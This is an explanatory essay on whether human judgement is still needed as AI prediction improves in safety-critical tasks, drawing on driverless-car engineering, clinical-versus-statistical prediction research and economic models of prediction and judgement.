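# Is human judgement still needed as AI prediction improves in safety-critical tasks?

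## Prediction, judgement and control: what the words mean

A safety-critical task is one in which an error can kill or injure people, or do comparable irreversible harm. Examples include driving, flying an airliner, reading a scan for cancer and aiming a weapon. For most of the history of these tasks, people did the perceiving and deciding, while machines supplied force, speed or a warning light. Over the past decade, engineers have handed much of the perceiving to machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such software now drives cars on some city streets with nobody at the wheel.

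Whether a person still has anything to contribute as AI prediction improves depends on what they contributed before. The usual word for that contribution is judgement, which covers at least three different things. The case of a driverless car helps to separate them. The car is travelling down a city street at 50 km/h in the rain, and someone is standing at the kerb ahead.

### From the sensor to the brake

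The car's sensors first collect raw signals. Waymo, whose driverless taxis had covered more than 200 million miles by August 2026, uses three kinds of sensor. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar measures distance with laser light to give the shape of the scene, cameras capture signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed through rain or fog that would block a camera's view.

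Perception turns those signals into objects, such as a pedestrian standing still on the pavement. Prediction then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), defines prediction as using known information to generate new information, which includes a "nowcast" of the present as well as a forecast. By that definition, perception is also prediction, because the software uses the signals to infer what the shape at the kerb is.

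Vinkestijn and You (2026), in *GLANCE-LT*, calculated that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h, so a car needs two to four seconds' notice that a pedestrian will cross. Walking direction is a weak clue that far ahead. In dashcam footage from Toronto, 38% of the people who went on to cross were moving towards the road four seconds beforehand, against 30% of those who did not cross. Head direction was a better clue, as 73% of the crossers had their heads turned to the road, against 37% of the others. Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they are made. Vinkestijn and You cite an earlier system whose F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.84 at one second to 0.61 at four. They also describe a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which a self-driving test vehicle detected a woman on foot 5.6 seconds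 before it hit her, but its software recognised the coming crash with only 1.2 seconds left.

Suppose the software puts the chance that the figure at the kerb will step out at 5%. That number does not settle whether to brake. Someone also has to say how bad it would be to hit the pedestrian, and how bad it would be to brake hard for nobody, with passengers on board and another car close behind on a wet road. If a collision counts as 99 times as bad as a needless stop, braking is the better choice whenever the chance of a crossing is above 1%. If it counts as only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. The same 5% forecast then leads to opposite actions. (The sum assumes that braking would prevent the collision.)

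Choosing and acting come next. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides the choice into a behaviour (such as waiting or overtaking), a collision-free path and a speed at each point along it. A control module then works the steering, throttle and brake. The paper groups all these tasks under "sense", "plan" and "act", with no separate step for valuing the outcomes. In practice, engineers build those values into the planning software when they choose its cost and reward terms.

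Waymo's system has two checks. On board, a separate layer tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Afterwards, a program called the Critic goes through the driving logs and flags poor driving. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company then generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour, trains the system on them, and tests the result in simulation. It releases a new version only once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

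### What machine learning has improved

The clearest gains are in perception and prediction. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, a review by Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), describes a chain of separate software modules in which learned methods have spread because they are more accurate than the older ones. Waymo has since merged many small modules into a few large models, and the learned part of its system now generates the car's path as well as forecasting what other road users will do. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, describe their systems in much the same way.

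AI prediction is likely to keep improving. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo technical report, describes models trained on about 500,000 hours of driving. Their performance improved as a power law of the computing power used, which means that each doubling of computing power brought roughly the same proportional gain.

Software can also learn values that nobody wrote down. In *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, the economists Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2016) described how developers had recast driving as a single prediction: "What would a human driver do?" Software that learns to answer this copies the steering and braking of the people in its training data, along with whatever balance they struck between caution and haste. The economists conceded that the line between judgement and prediction "isn't clear cut", and much of the later argument depends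 on that concession.

### Calibration

The sum at the kerb works only if the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. Learned models are often overconfident, and engineers correct them after training. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method, temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score by a constant before converting it to a probability. For example, a raw score of 2.2 normally converts to 90%, but dividing it by 2 gives 1.1, which converts to 75%.

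This correction does not change how the software ranks the cases, so it does not make the software better at telling who will cross. A program that gave every pedestrian the citywide average would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish those who will cross from those who won't. Calibration can also fail when the scene is unlike the training data. Ashayer and colleagues therefore measure how far each new case is from the cases the model was trained on. Setting aside the fifth of cases farthest from the training data raised accuracy on the rest by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

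Their work also contains an implicit value judgement. To turn probabilities into a yes or a no, they chose the cut-off that did best on a measure dominated by the F1 score, which penalises a missed crosser and a false alarm equally. That is reasonable for comparing models on a benchmark, but hardly anyone would weigh the two errors equally on a street.

### Three things called judgement

Valuation means judging how good or bad each possible outcome is. It sets the threshold at the kerb, and it is what Agrawal and his co-authors mean by "judgement".

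Situational judgement is working out what is going on, and what matters, in a case that the rules and data do not cover. Ullrich and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two roads that have the same amount of free space ahead. One is a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane, and the free space is safe to use. The other runs between a school and a waiting school bus just after lessons end, so children may step out from between parked cars. On a holiday, that danger largely disappears. Ullrich and colleagues judged that human drivers were still better at combining such facts.

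Developers are working on this weakness. Waymo has added a model trained on both images and language. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire and the lanes beside it may be clear, but the model can signal that the car should turn round. Waymo also uses the model to interpret a police officer's hand signals. Such models are too slow to control a car directly, so they pass hints to a faster system. Situational judgement should therefore be defined as a task that has to be done, whether by a person or a machine.

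Authority is the right to set or change the goal, along with responsibility for the result. Unlike the other two, it is not a skill, and nobody gains it by forecasting well. A surgeon may know better than the patient what an operation will do but still need the patient's consent.

A person can lose one of these roles and keep another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) describe four functions that engineers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A passenger in a driverless taxi performs none of these functions on the road but still chooses the destination. The industry's reference document, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also treats decisions about whether, when and where to travel as separate from the driving task.

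### Before, during and after

People can exercise judgement at design time, when they set a system's goals, thresholds and limits; at run time, when the system acts; or in a review after the event. When a self-driving car encounters a pedestrian at the kerb, run time lasts a few seconds at most and can be far shorter. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car. Nobody in an office can weigh a pedestrian's safety against a passenger's comfort in that time. If anyone weighed them at all, they did so months earlier, when choosing what the software would try to avoid.

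Review is slower, and people can take a larger part in it. Waymo uses the Critic to sort through millions of miles a week so that its engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. It says that "expert human judgment" supplements its measurements when it decides whether to deploy. Reviewers' conclusions then shape the design of the next version.

Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person monitor, correct, stop or overrule an automated system. It can mean very different things depending on when the person gets involved.

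### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automated driving everywhere a person could drive). At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and correct the system when needed. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarises this as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3 the system does all the driving and the person may stop watching, but must take over when the system issues a request, usually with several seconds' warning. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having watched it. At Level 4 no one in the car has to watch or take over, and designers may prevent a passenger from taking over if that lowers the risk of a crash. The levels describe the role a design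 assigns to a person, not how well the person performs it, so someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still counts as the driver.

A Level 4 system does all this only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers built it for. This domain may or may not include heavy rain. When the car reaches the limit of this domain, or a part fails, the system must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

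However, stopping is not always safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier simulations by several of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line. They concluded that this could be unsafe, given the reaction times of the drivers behind.

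People can help a driverless car remotely in two ways. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice while it continues to drive itself. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for an object in its lane; an assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two by where the person's input goes. It is assistance if it goes to sensing or planning, where the car's software may still check or override it, and driving if it goes straight to the controls. The two can't be told apart by the person's equipment, because an assistant could turn a steering wheel just to show the car which way to go around an obstacle.

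The distinction matters for safety, as an example from Brettin and colleagues shows. A car reaches a construction site outside its design domain, calls a remote operator and proceeds with the operator's guidance. If the connection fails partway through, the car loses that guidance in a place its software was not built to handle.

### Three positions

One view is that once a machine predicts better than people in a safety-critical task, people should leave the task to it, because their interventions will mostly add error. A second view, from economics, is that prediction and judgement are different inputs to a decision, so better prediction makes it more important to have people who can say what the outcomes are worth. A third is that some human judgement must remain however good the machine becomes. This view is best known from the demand for "meaningful human control" over weapons.

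They disagree about whether people can settle the values in advance, including for situations nobody has yet met. They also disagree about how much the safety of today's driverless cars depends on people in the background, whether adding a person to a good predictor improves the result, and whether that person could step in quickly enough to matter. Finally, they disagree about who is entitled to make a decision that may kill someone and who must answer for it afterwards, and accident statistics cannot resolve that dispute.

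## The view that better prediction replaces the person

The case for taking people out of run-time decisions is older than machine learning. It began with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book by the psychologist Paul Meehl about how psychologists and psychiatrists forecast what their patients will do. Meehl distinguished clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts about a patient in his or her head, from statistical prediction, in which a clerk enters the same facts into a formula. He found about 20 studies that compared the two methods, and in all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert.

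Before reviewing Meehl's arguments in *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), the psychologist William Grove had tested Meehl's conclusion on a much larger scale. Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies in which people and formulas had predicted something about human health or behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, they were similarly accurate. Meehl put the experts' share lower, at no more than 5%, in a later preface that Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* summarises.

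The philosophers Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, drew a "Golden Rule" from this record: given the same evidence, a statistical rule predicts at least as reliably as a human expert, and usually more so. They limited the Golden Rule to "problems of social prediction". The studies mostly concern forecasts about people, made from facts that somebody had already gathered and written down. The studies did not test whether a formula could spot a pedestrian in the rain, so anyone who applies Meehl's conclusion to driving needs separate evidence that machines can now perceive the road as well.

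### Why formulas win

Even a crude formula can beat an expert. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes studied linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights by fitting them to past cases. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tried cruder methods on data from earlier studies. They fitted one formula to the human judges' forecasts, so that it copied the judges' habits without using any outcomes. For a second, they drew the weights at random, 10,000 times per study, fixing only whether each fact should count for or against. For a third, they put all the facts on a common scale and weighted them equally.

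The table gives the average correlation between forecast and outcome, on which 1 would be perfect.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
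| Staff ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In every row, the formula that copied the judges beat the judges themselves. The usual explanation is that the formula always gives the same fact the same weight, while people give it more weight on some days than on others, perhaps because they are tired or still thinking about the previous case. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) call this scatter "noise" and report that when pathologists rated the severity of biopsy results twice, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.61. If the noise is random, it multiplies the correlation between a judge's forecasts and the outcome by 0.78, the square root of 0.61. A pathologist whose ratings would correlate with survival at 0.50 without noise would then reach only 0.39.

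Noise can't be the whole explanation. If inconsistency were the judges' only fault, a formula that copied their habits would beat one with random weights, but it did worse in three of the four rows. The judges applied their weights inconsistently, and the weights themselves were not especially good.

Dawes thought experts were good at choosing which facts to look at but poor at combining them. His best example is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, all of whom died. Doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the coded features did predict survival.

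### The argument against the override

Applied to a safety-critical task, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Most failures in the task come from misperceiving the situation or mispredicting what will happen next.
2. Machines now make fewer of these errors than people do.
3. A person who can overrule the better predictor will spoil right answers more often than he or she corrects wrong ones.
4. The power to overrule therefore costs lives, and designers should remove it.

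The usual evidence on why drivers fail is a US government survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007. Singh (2015), summarising the survey for NHTSA, attributed the last critical failure before the crash to a driver in 94% of cases, but warned that this was not the same as the cause. Of the drivers' failures, 41% were recognition errors, such as inattention, and 33% were decision errors, such as misjudging a gap or driving too fast for the conditions.

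Crashes caused by inattention or misjudged gaps fit the argument well. Speeding fits it less well, because a driver who speeds may predict the risk accurately and accept it anyway. The same is true of many people who run red lights or drive after drinking. Software prevents these crashes too, but by keeping to a balance between speed and caution that engineers chose beforehand. Some of the gain from automation therefore comes from making that choice during design instead of while driving, and would exist even if the software predicted no better than a sober driver.

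### Physicians who want physicians out of the loop

The claim that machines make fewer errors has outspoken defenders in medicine. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA essay from August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his colleague Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla argue that AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. They also argue, based on pooled trials of people working with AI, that having a doctor check the AI for errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve" its performance. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

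Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out much of the evidence for this view. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In 159 simulated consultations, evaluators rated a Google system's history-taking favourably 85% of the time, against 50% for doctors. The most persuasive evidence is a randomised trial from 2023, because it measured an outcome in patients. People with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days when a voice-based AI adjusted it, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary medical care. However, adjusting insulin is a narrow task with a measurable target, which suits a machine.

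The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations. Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote it, also have commercial interests in the subject. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

The oncologist Vinay Prasad objects that in every study where a model beat doctors, a human expert had assembled, checked and edited the case before the model saw it. This is Dawes's division of labour again, with people choosing the facts and the machine combining them. If Prasad is right, the studies show that a machine can combine the facts but don't test whether it can choose them. The objection is weaker for driverless cars, which gather their own facts without a person preparing them first.

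Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, doubts that better scores on these tasks will mean healthier patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI assistant improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial shows that a measured part of care can improve while patients do no better. It provides little evidence about AI on its own, because it tested clinicians with an AI assistant, the arrangement Emanuel and his co-authors expect to do worse.

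### Advocates of driverless cars

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin makes a similar case for driverless cars. In NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), the interviewer told him she wanted a human to be able to intervene in risky situations, and asked whether that was illogical. Slotkin called it "a natural human tendency" to fear what we think we cannot control. He compared it to people who trust themselves to drive after two drinks but fear a robot that is "statistically better than me". On his account, people want an override because they want to feel in control, and they should change their minds in light of the data.

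In an essay for The New York Times, Slotkin compared the evidence to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *AI vs. Human Drivers* that the essay "honestly sounds like it was paid for by Waymo". Slotkin denies being paid for his advocacy or having a financial interest in any driverless-car company, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026).

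Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol then organised Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America's Road Deaths*, which 18 other clinicians initially signed. Its argument is based on large reductions in serious crashes reported in a study by Waymo employees and in the company's later data. The signatories want regulators to allow driverless cars, but they also ask for independent safety audits and say they are "not asking anyone to surrender their keys".

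Topol does not extend his position to medicine. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports that he responded to the JAMA essay by saying that its claim "remains unproven", since the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. Driverless cars have covered many millions of miles among real pedestrians, but autonomous diagnosis has no comparable record. Someone can therefore consistently accept the argument for one task and reject it for another.

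### How often an override has to be right

In the same interview, Emanuel said that if AI is right 99.9% of the time and doctors overrule it, "they can also introduce errors", and that the better the AI becomes, the more likely it is that overruling it is a mistake.

As a machine becomes more accurate, a doctor who reviews its diagnoses can begin to add more errors than they remove, even if their own skill is unchanged, because there are fewer errors left to correct. Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 diagnoses, catches half of the machine's errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct answers. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the doctor corrects 50 errors and introduces 45, a small gain. If it is right 99% of the time, the doctor corrects five and introduces about 50. At 99.9%, the doctor has an even chance of catching the one remaining error and still introduces about 50. To break even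 at that level, the doctor would have to wrongly change no more than about one correct answer in 2,000.

The calculation assumes that people will override the machine as often as they do now, even as it improves. But a doctor who knows the machine's record may learn to override it less. According to Medical Economics, the essay's reason for doubting this is algorithm aversion, a tendency to override a formula even after being told that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Dawes had encountered something similar decades earlier, when a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis because it made "obvious errors". To his knowledge, nobody had ever found a clinician who did better.

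Even if most overrides are mistaken, they do not necessarily lead to more deaths, because the result also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the example of the car at the kerb, suppose that a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop. Suppose also that the car is right in 99% of cases, that all its errors are failures to brake, and that a person can intervene only by ordering a stop in time to prevent a collision. With the doctor's error rates, that person prevents five collisions in 1,000 cases and causes about 50 needless stops. About nine in ten interventions are wrong, but the override is still well worth having. The harm from needless stops equals the benefit of preventing collisions only when the car is right about 99.9% of the time.

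Critics put a version of this point to Dawes, objecting that correlations ignore how some errors are more serious than others. He replied that most social choices are comparative. A university with a fixed number of places, for example, needs only to rank its applicants. That reply is reasonable for admissions but weak for driving, where the car has to decide whether to brake for a particular pedestrian rather than rank pedestrians. A defender of automation could give a better reply, that a well-designed car already brakes at the 1% threshold implied by the 99-to-1 weighting, so a person who orders extra stops adds caution that the weighting does not justify. This reply works if the engineers chose the right weighting and it still suits the street the car is on.

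### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose the formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but someone knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, because they are too rare to have shown up in the data, and this one fact outweighs everything it does account for.

Meehl replied to those who built on the broken-leg example that people see such exceptions too often. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula therefore make more wrong changes than right ones. A real broken leg is easy to verify and nearly settles the outcome, but clinicians usually offer only an impression, such as a feeling that this patient is different. The paper allowed that clinicians who overruled the formula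 very sparingly might improve on it, though nobody had tested this properly.

Dawes also thought that making exceptions could be unfair. If a university admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it turns away someone with a higher score who might have an equally impressive talent that no one looked for.

The exception depends on the person having information the machine lacks, and that advantage is shrinking. A formula in 1954 had perhaps a dozen inputs, and a broken leg would not have been one of them. A driverless car takes in the whole scene around it and can now make some sense of oddities such as Waymo's burning vehicle. On a city street, the car may often have more information than a person watching through its cameras from an office, who does not sense the scene as fully. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Robert Wachter (2026) disagrees with Emanuel about the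 future of doctors but agrees that AI will learn to make sense of messy, real-world cases. He notes that until recently many people expected that skill to remain distinctly human.

A machine that receives a fact may still not know what it means. Hardly any training data will include a particular rare event, so the machine has to reason about it from general knowledge, as you did about the professor's leg. General-purpose models can increasingly do this, but they have been weakest on unusual cases. The JAMA essay acknowledges that doctors matched or beat AI in a few of the recent studies, some of which involved cases with atypical features. The essay's comparison with chess, where computers alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers by 2017, does not address this problem, because both players can see the entire board and chess has no equivalent of the broken leg.

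Some facts will never reach the AI system. A patient may tell a nurse something that nobody records, or a cyberattack may take the hospital's computers offline. Emanuel accepts the point about cyberattacks and says that hospitals will still need doctors who can work without AI.

### Who chose the goal

These writers argue for replacing human judgement only while the system is running, and none claims that a machine can do without human decisions entirely. Emanuel wants regulators to decide when an autonomous system is ready for patients, and wants someone to settle who is liable for its mistakes. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that Emanuel, Wachter and the economist Alon Bergman support licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors, which would have people set the standard beforehand and check the results afterwards. Slotkin also relies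 on human review. After Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, he pointed out that the company had identified the problem and issued a recall to update the software.

Dawes made the division explicit, using a 1974 dispute in Denver as his example. The police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one that was more likely to stop a person from firing back. Opponents said it would cause far worse injuries. Both sides argued for or against particular bullets and brought in ballistics experts for support, so they mixed up the question of what a police bullet ought to do with the question of what each bullet does.

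Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the questions by first asking the policymakers which effects of a bullet mattered. Their answers reduced to stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The researchers then asked the ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those effects alone. Since the policymakers could not agree on how much each effect should count, the researchers weighted all three equally. The bullet that scored best overall had more stopping power than the standard one and less risk of injury, and the city council accepted it.

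Dawes presents this as one more success for equal weights, but these weights express a value judgement. When he weighted test scores equally to predict students' grades, he could check the forecasts against the grades they later got. No later measurement could have shown that an injury to a suspect and the safety of a police officer deserve equal weight. The people of Denver would still have had to accept or reject that weighting, even with a better forecast of what the bullets would do.

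## The view that prediction and judgement need each other

The Denver dispute depended on the difference between forecasting outcomes and valuing them. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have built a theory around that difference. They treat prediction and judgement as two inputs to a decision, and ask how the value of judgement changes when machines make prediction cheap. Economists call two inputs complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with printers and ink, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable, as with butter and margarine.

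Even if prediction and judgement are complements, the person who supplies the judgement may not need to be present when the machine acts.

### A safe action and a risky one

Agrawal and colleagues give the example of software that reads a scan and reports that a mass in the liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Someone still has to work out the value of doing a biopsy, and of leaving the mass alone, in each of those three cases. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a person discovers these payoffs only by thinking, which takes time, whereas textbook decision theory treats them as known.

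The model has two actions and two possible states of the world. The safe action has the same payoff in both states. The risky action's payoff may be higher or lower than that, and the person does not know beforehand which it will be in either state. A machine can identify which state has arisen, but not the risky action's payoff in that state.

In an invented example, the safe action has a payoff of 6. There are two equally likely states, and in each the risky action is equally likely to have a payoff of 10 or −10. If thinking takes no effort, the average payoffs are as follows.

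| | Payoffs unknown | Payoffs worked out |
|---|---|---|
| State unknown | 6 | 7 |
| State revealed by the machine | 6 | 8 |

The machine is useless to someone who has not worked out the payoffs, because knowing the state does not tell them whether the risky action is good in that state. Working out the payoffs without the machine helps a little, because a quarter of the time the risky action is good in both states and the person can take it without knowing which one will arise. If they also have the machine, they can take the risky action whenever it is good in the actual state, which is half the time. Working out the payoffs is therefore worth 1 without the machine and 2 with it.

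### When thinking has a cost

In the full model, the person has a chance λ of working out a payoff in each period, and a payoff one period later is worth a fraction δ of its value now. A person who thinks through one state keeps, on average, a share λ/(1 − δ(1 − λ)) of the decision's value. If λ is 50% and δ is 75%, that share is 80%.

The machine now also helps by showing the person which state to think about. With an 80% share, thinking about that state gives 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is better than settling for 6. Without the machine, the person may have to think through both states, which lowers the average to about 5, so it is better to settle for 6 without starting to think.

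The machine's value depends on how difficult thinking is. In this example, the machine is worth nothing when thinking preserves 70% of the decision's value, 0.4 at 80%, 1.2 at 90% and 1.0 at 100%. Prediction and judgement are complements as long as the machine's value rises as thinking gets easier. Once thinking becomes very easy, they become substitutes, because a person who can readily work out both states has less need of a machine to narrow them down. Agrawal and colleagues summarise their result as complementarity so long as judgement is "not too difficult", but their proof also shows that complementarity ends when judgement becomes very easy.

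### What complexity changes

Real tasks have more than two states. In the extended model, the machine can identify some states but cannot tell the rest apart, and the person takes the safe action in the rest. Adding states without improving prediction lowers the return to judgement, and better prediction restores it. Suppose there are ten equally likely states, the payoffs are the same as before, and thinking takes no time or effort. Judgement then adds 0.8 to the average payoff if the machine can identify four states, and 1.6 if it can identify eight. If there are 20 states and the machine can still identify only four, judgement adds 0.4.

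Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the most complex tasks "may be more, not less, amenable to automation". Common states come up so often that somebody already knows the best action, and engineers can program it. In the rarest states, nobody knows what to do beyond a cautious default, which engineers can program too. That leaves people with the states in between, which the machine can still recognise but which are too unusual for a stored answer.

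A driverless car that stops when it cannot interpret a scene follows such a default. However, the argument assumes that the safe action has a known payoff in every state. When a bank refuses a puzzling card payment, the cost is modest and fairly predictable. But a car that stops in moving traffic may cause a crash behind it, so rare states in driving may still need something better than a default.

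### Hidden opportunities and hidden costs

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, consider a person who knows roughly what the risky action pays but may have missed an opportunity or a cost. Suppose the risky action pays 10 in a good state and −10 in a bad one, while the safe action still pays 6. Occasionally a hidden opportunity adds 14 to the payoff in the good state, or a hidden cost takes 14 away.

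Without a machine, the person chooses the safe action. Discovering a hidden cost has no value because the person would still make that choice. The person would switch to the risky action after discovering a hidden opportunity, since its average payoff would then be 7 (halfway between 24 and −10).

When the machine reports a good state, the person will already take the risky action, so spotting a hidden opportunity doesn't change the decision. But a hidden cost reduces that action's payoff from an expected 10 to −4, and a person who spots it can switch to the safe action and get 6. Better prediction therefore makes finding hidden costs more valuable and finding hidden opportunities less valuable.

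In slides on this work, Agrawal and colleagues apply the result to radiology. The safe action is an invasive procedure to identify a mass, and the risky one is to wait and see whether more symptoms develop. As software gets better at reading scans, doctors wait more often, and people help most by noticing why a particular patient should not wait. Similarly, a driverless car with good forecasts keeps moving where a less certain driver would slow down, so people help most by noticing a reason to stop that the software has missed.

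Prediction can also make outcomes more variable. If the machine's reports of a good state are right 90% of the time, acting on them gives an average payoff of 8, which beats the safe payoff of 6. But one report in ten leads to a payoff of −10, which always playing safe would have avoided. A bank might readily accept that risk. In a safety-critical task the −10 could be a death, and the people exposed to the risk might not accept it in return for a higher average.

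The two papers differ on how designers should respond. In the 2018 paper, a person who is good at spotting hidden downsides can justify a machine that offers predictions more often but less reliably, because the person partly protects against its mistakes. In the 2019 chapter, better judgement makes accuracy more important than frequency. Both results can be correct because the models differ in their details, but neither supports a general rule that a good human checker justifies a less accurate machine.

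### Why people leave decisions to the machine

A person usually oversees many decisions, and their judgement gets worse as they spread their attention. Agrawal and colleagues show that the person should therefore leave some decisions to the machine, even where human input would improve the result.

In a hypothetical example, a supervisor can watch up to four road junctions where driverless cars sometimes miss a hidden danger. The expected harm from these misses is 100 a year at the first junction and 50, 20 and 10 at the others. The supervisor catches 90% of the dangers when watching one junction, 70% with two, 50% with three and 40% with all four.

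Watching the worst two junctions prevents 105 units of harm, more than any other choice. Watching the third as well would prevent 10 units there but 30 fewer at the first two. The supervisor keeps formal authority over all four junctions, but the machine's prediction determines what happens at the two unwatched ones.

If dangers at the first junction become twice as common, the supervisor does best to watch only that junction, which prevents 180 units of harm instead of 175, and to leave the other three to the machine. In the model, too, as situations that call for judgement become more frequent, people concentrate on fewer of them. Better prediction can shift the boundary between what people handle and what they leave to the machine in either direction.

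A human may therefore be in charge of all four junctions on paper while nobody is looking at two of them, even if the supervisor is diligent and doesn't trust the machine too much.

### The braking threshold

The car at the kerb is a case of the same model, with braking as the cautious action. Let *p* be the chance that the pedestrian steps out, *H* the harm of hitting them and *C* the cost of a needless stop. Assume again that braking would prevent the collision. Driving on has an expected cost of *pH*, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Braking is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

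*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If *H* is 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1% when *C* is 1 and about 1% when *C* is 10. Two engineers who choose these different values of *C*, because they differ only on how bad a needless stop is, will disagree about whether to stop for a pedestrian whose chance of stepping out is between those thresholds.

The number of pedestrians this includes depends on the forecasts. The table uses a hypothetical case with three well-calibrated forecasters and 100,000 pedestrians at the kerb, 500 of whom will step out.

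| Forecaster | Below 0.1%: neither engineer brakes | Between: they disagree | Above 1%: both brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the average, 0.5% | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Sharper | 90,000 (at 0.05%) | 9,000 (at 0.5%) | 1,000 (at 41%) |
| Much sharper | 99,000 (at 0.01%) | 500 (at 0.5%) | 500 (at 97.5%) |

As the forecasts move towards 0 or 1, the choice between the two ratios matters in fewer cases. With the crudest forecaster, the choice determines whether the car brakes for everyone or for no one, while with the best it affects one pedestrian in 200. This is good evidence for the first position, since most disagreements about values no longer affect whether the car brakes once the forecasts are good enough.

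The ratio still affects the decision where the engineers agree. About ten of the 99,000 people in the bottom left of the table will step out, and neither engineer would have the car brake for anyone in that group. Both therefore accept about ten collisions to avoid 99,000 stops. Someone who set *H* at 20,000 and *C* at 1 would have a threshold of 0.005% and would brake for all 99,000.

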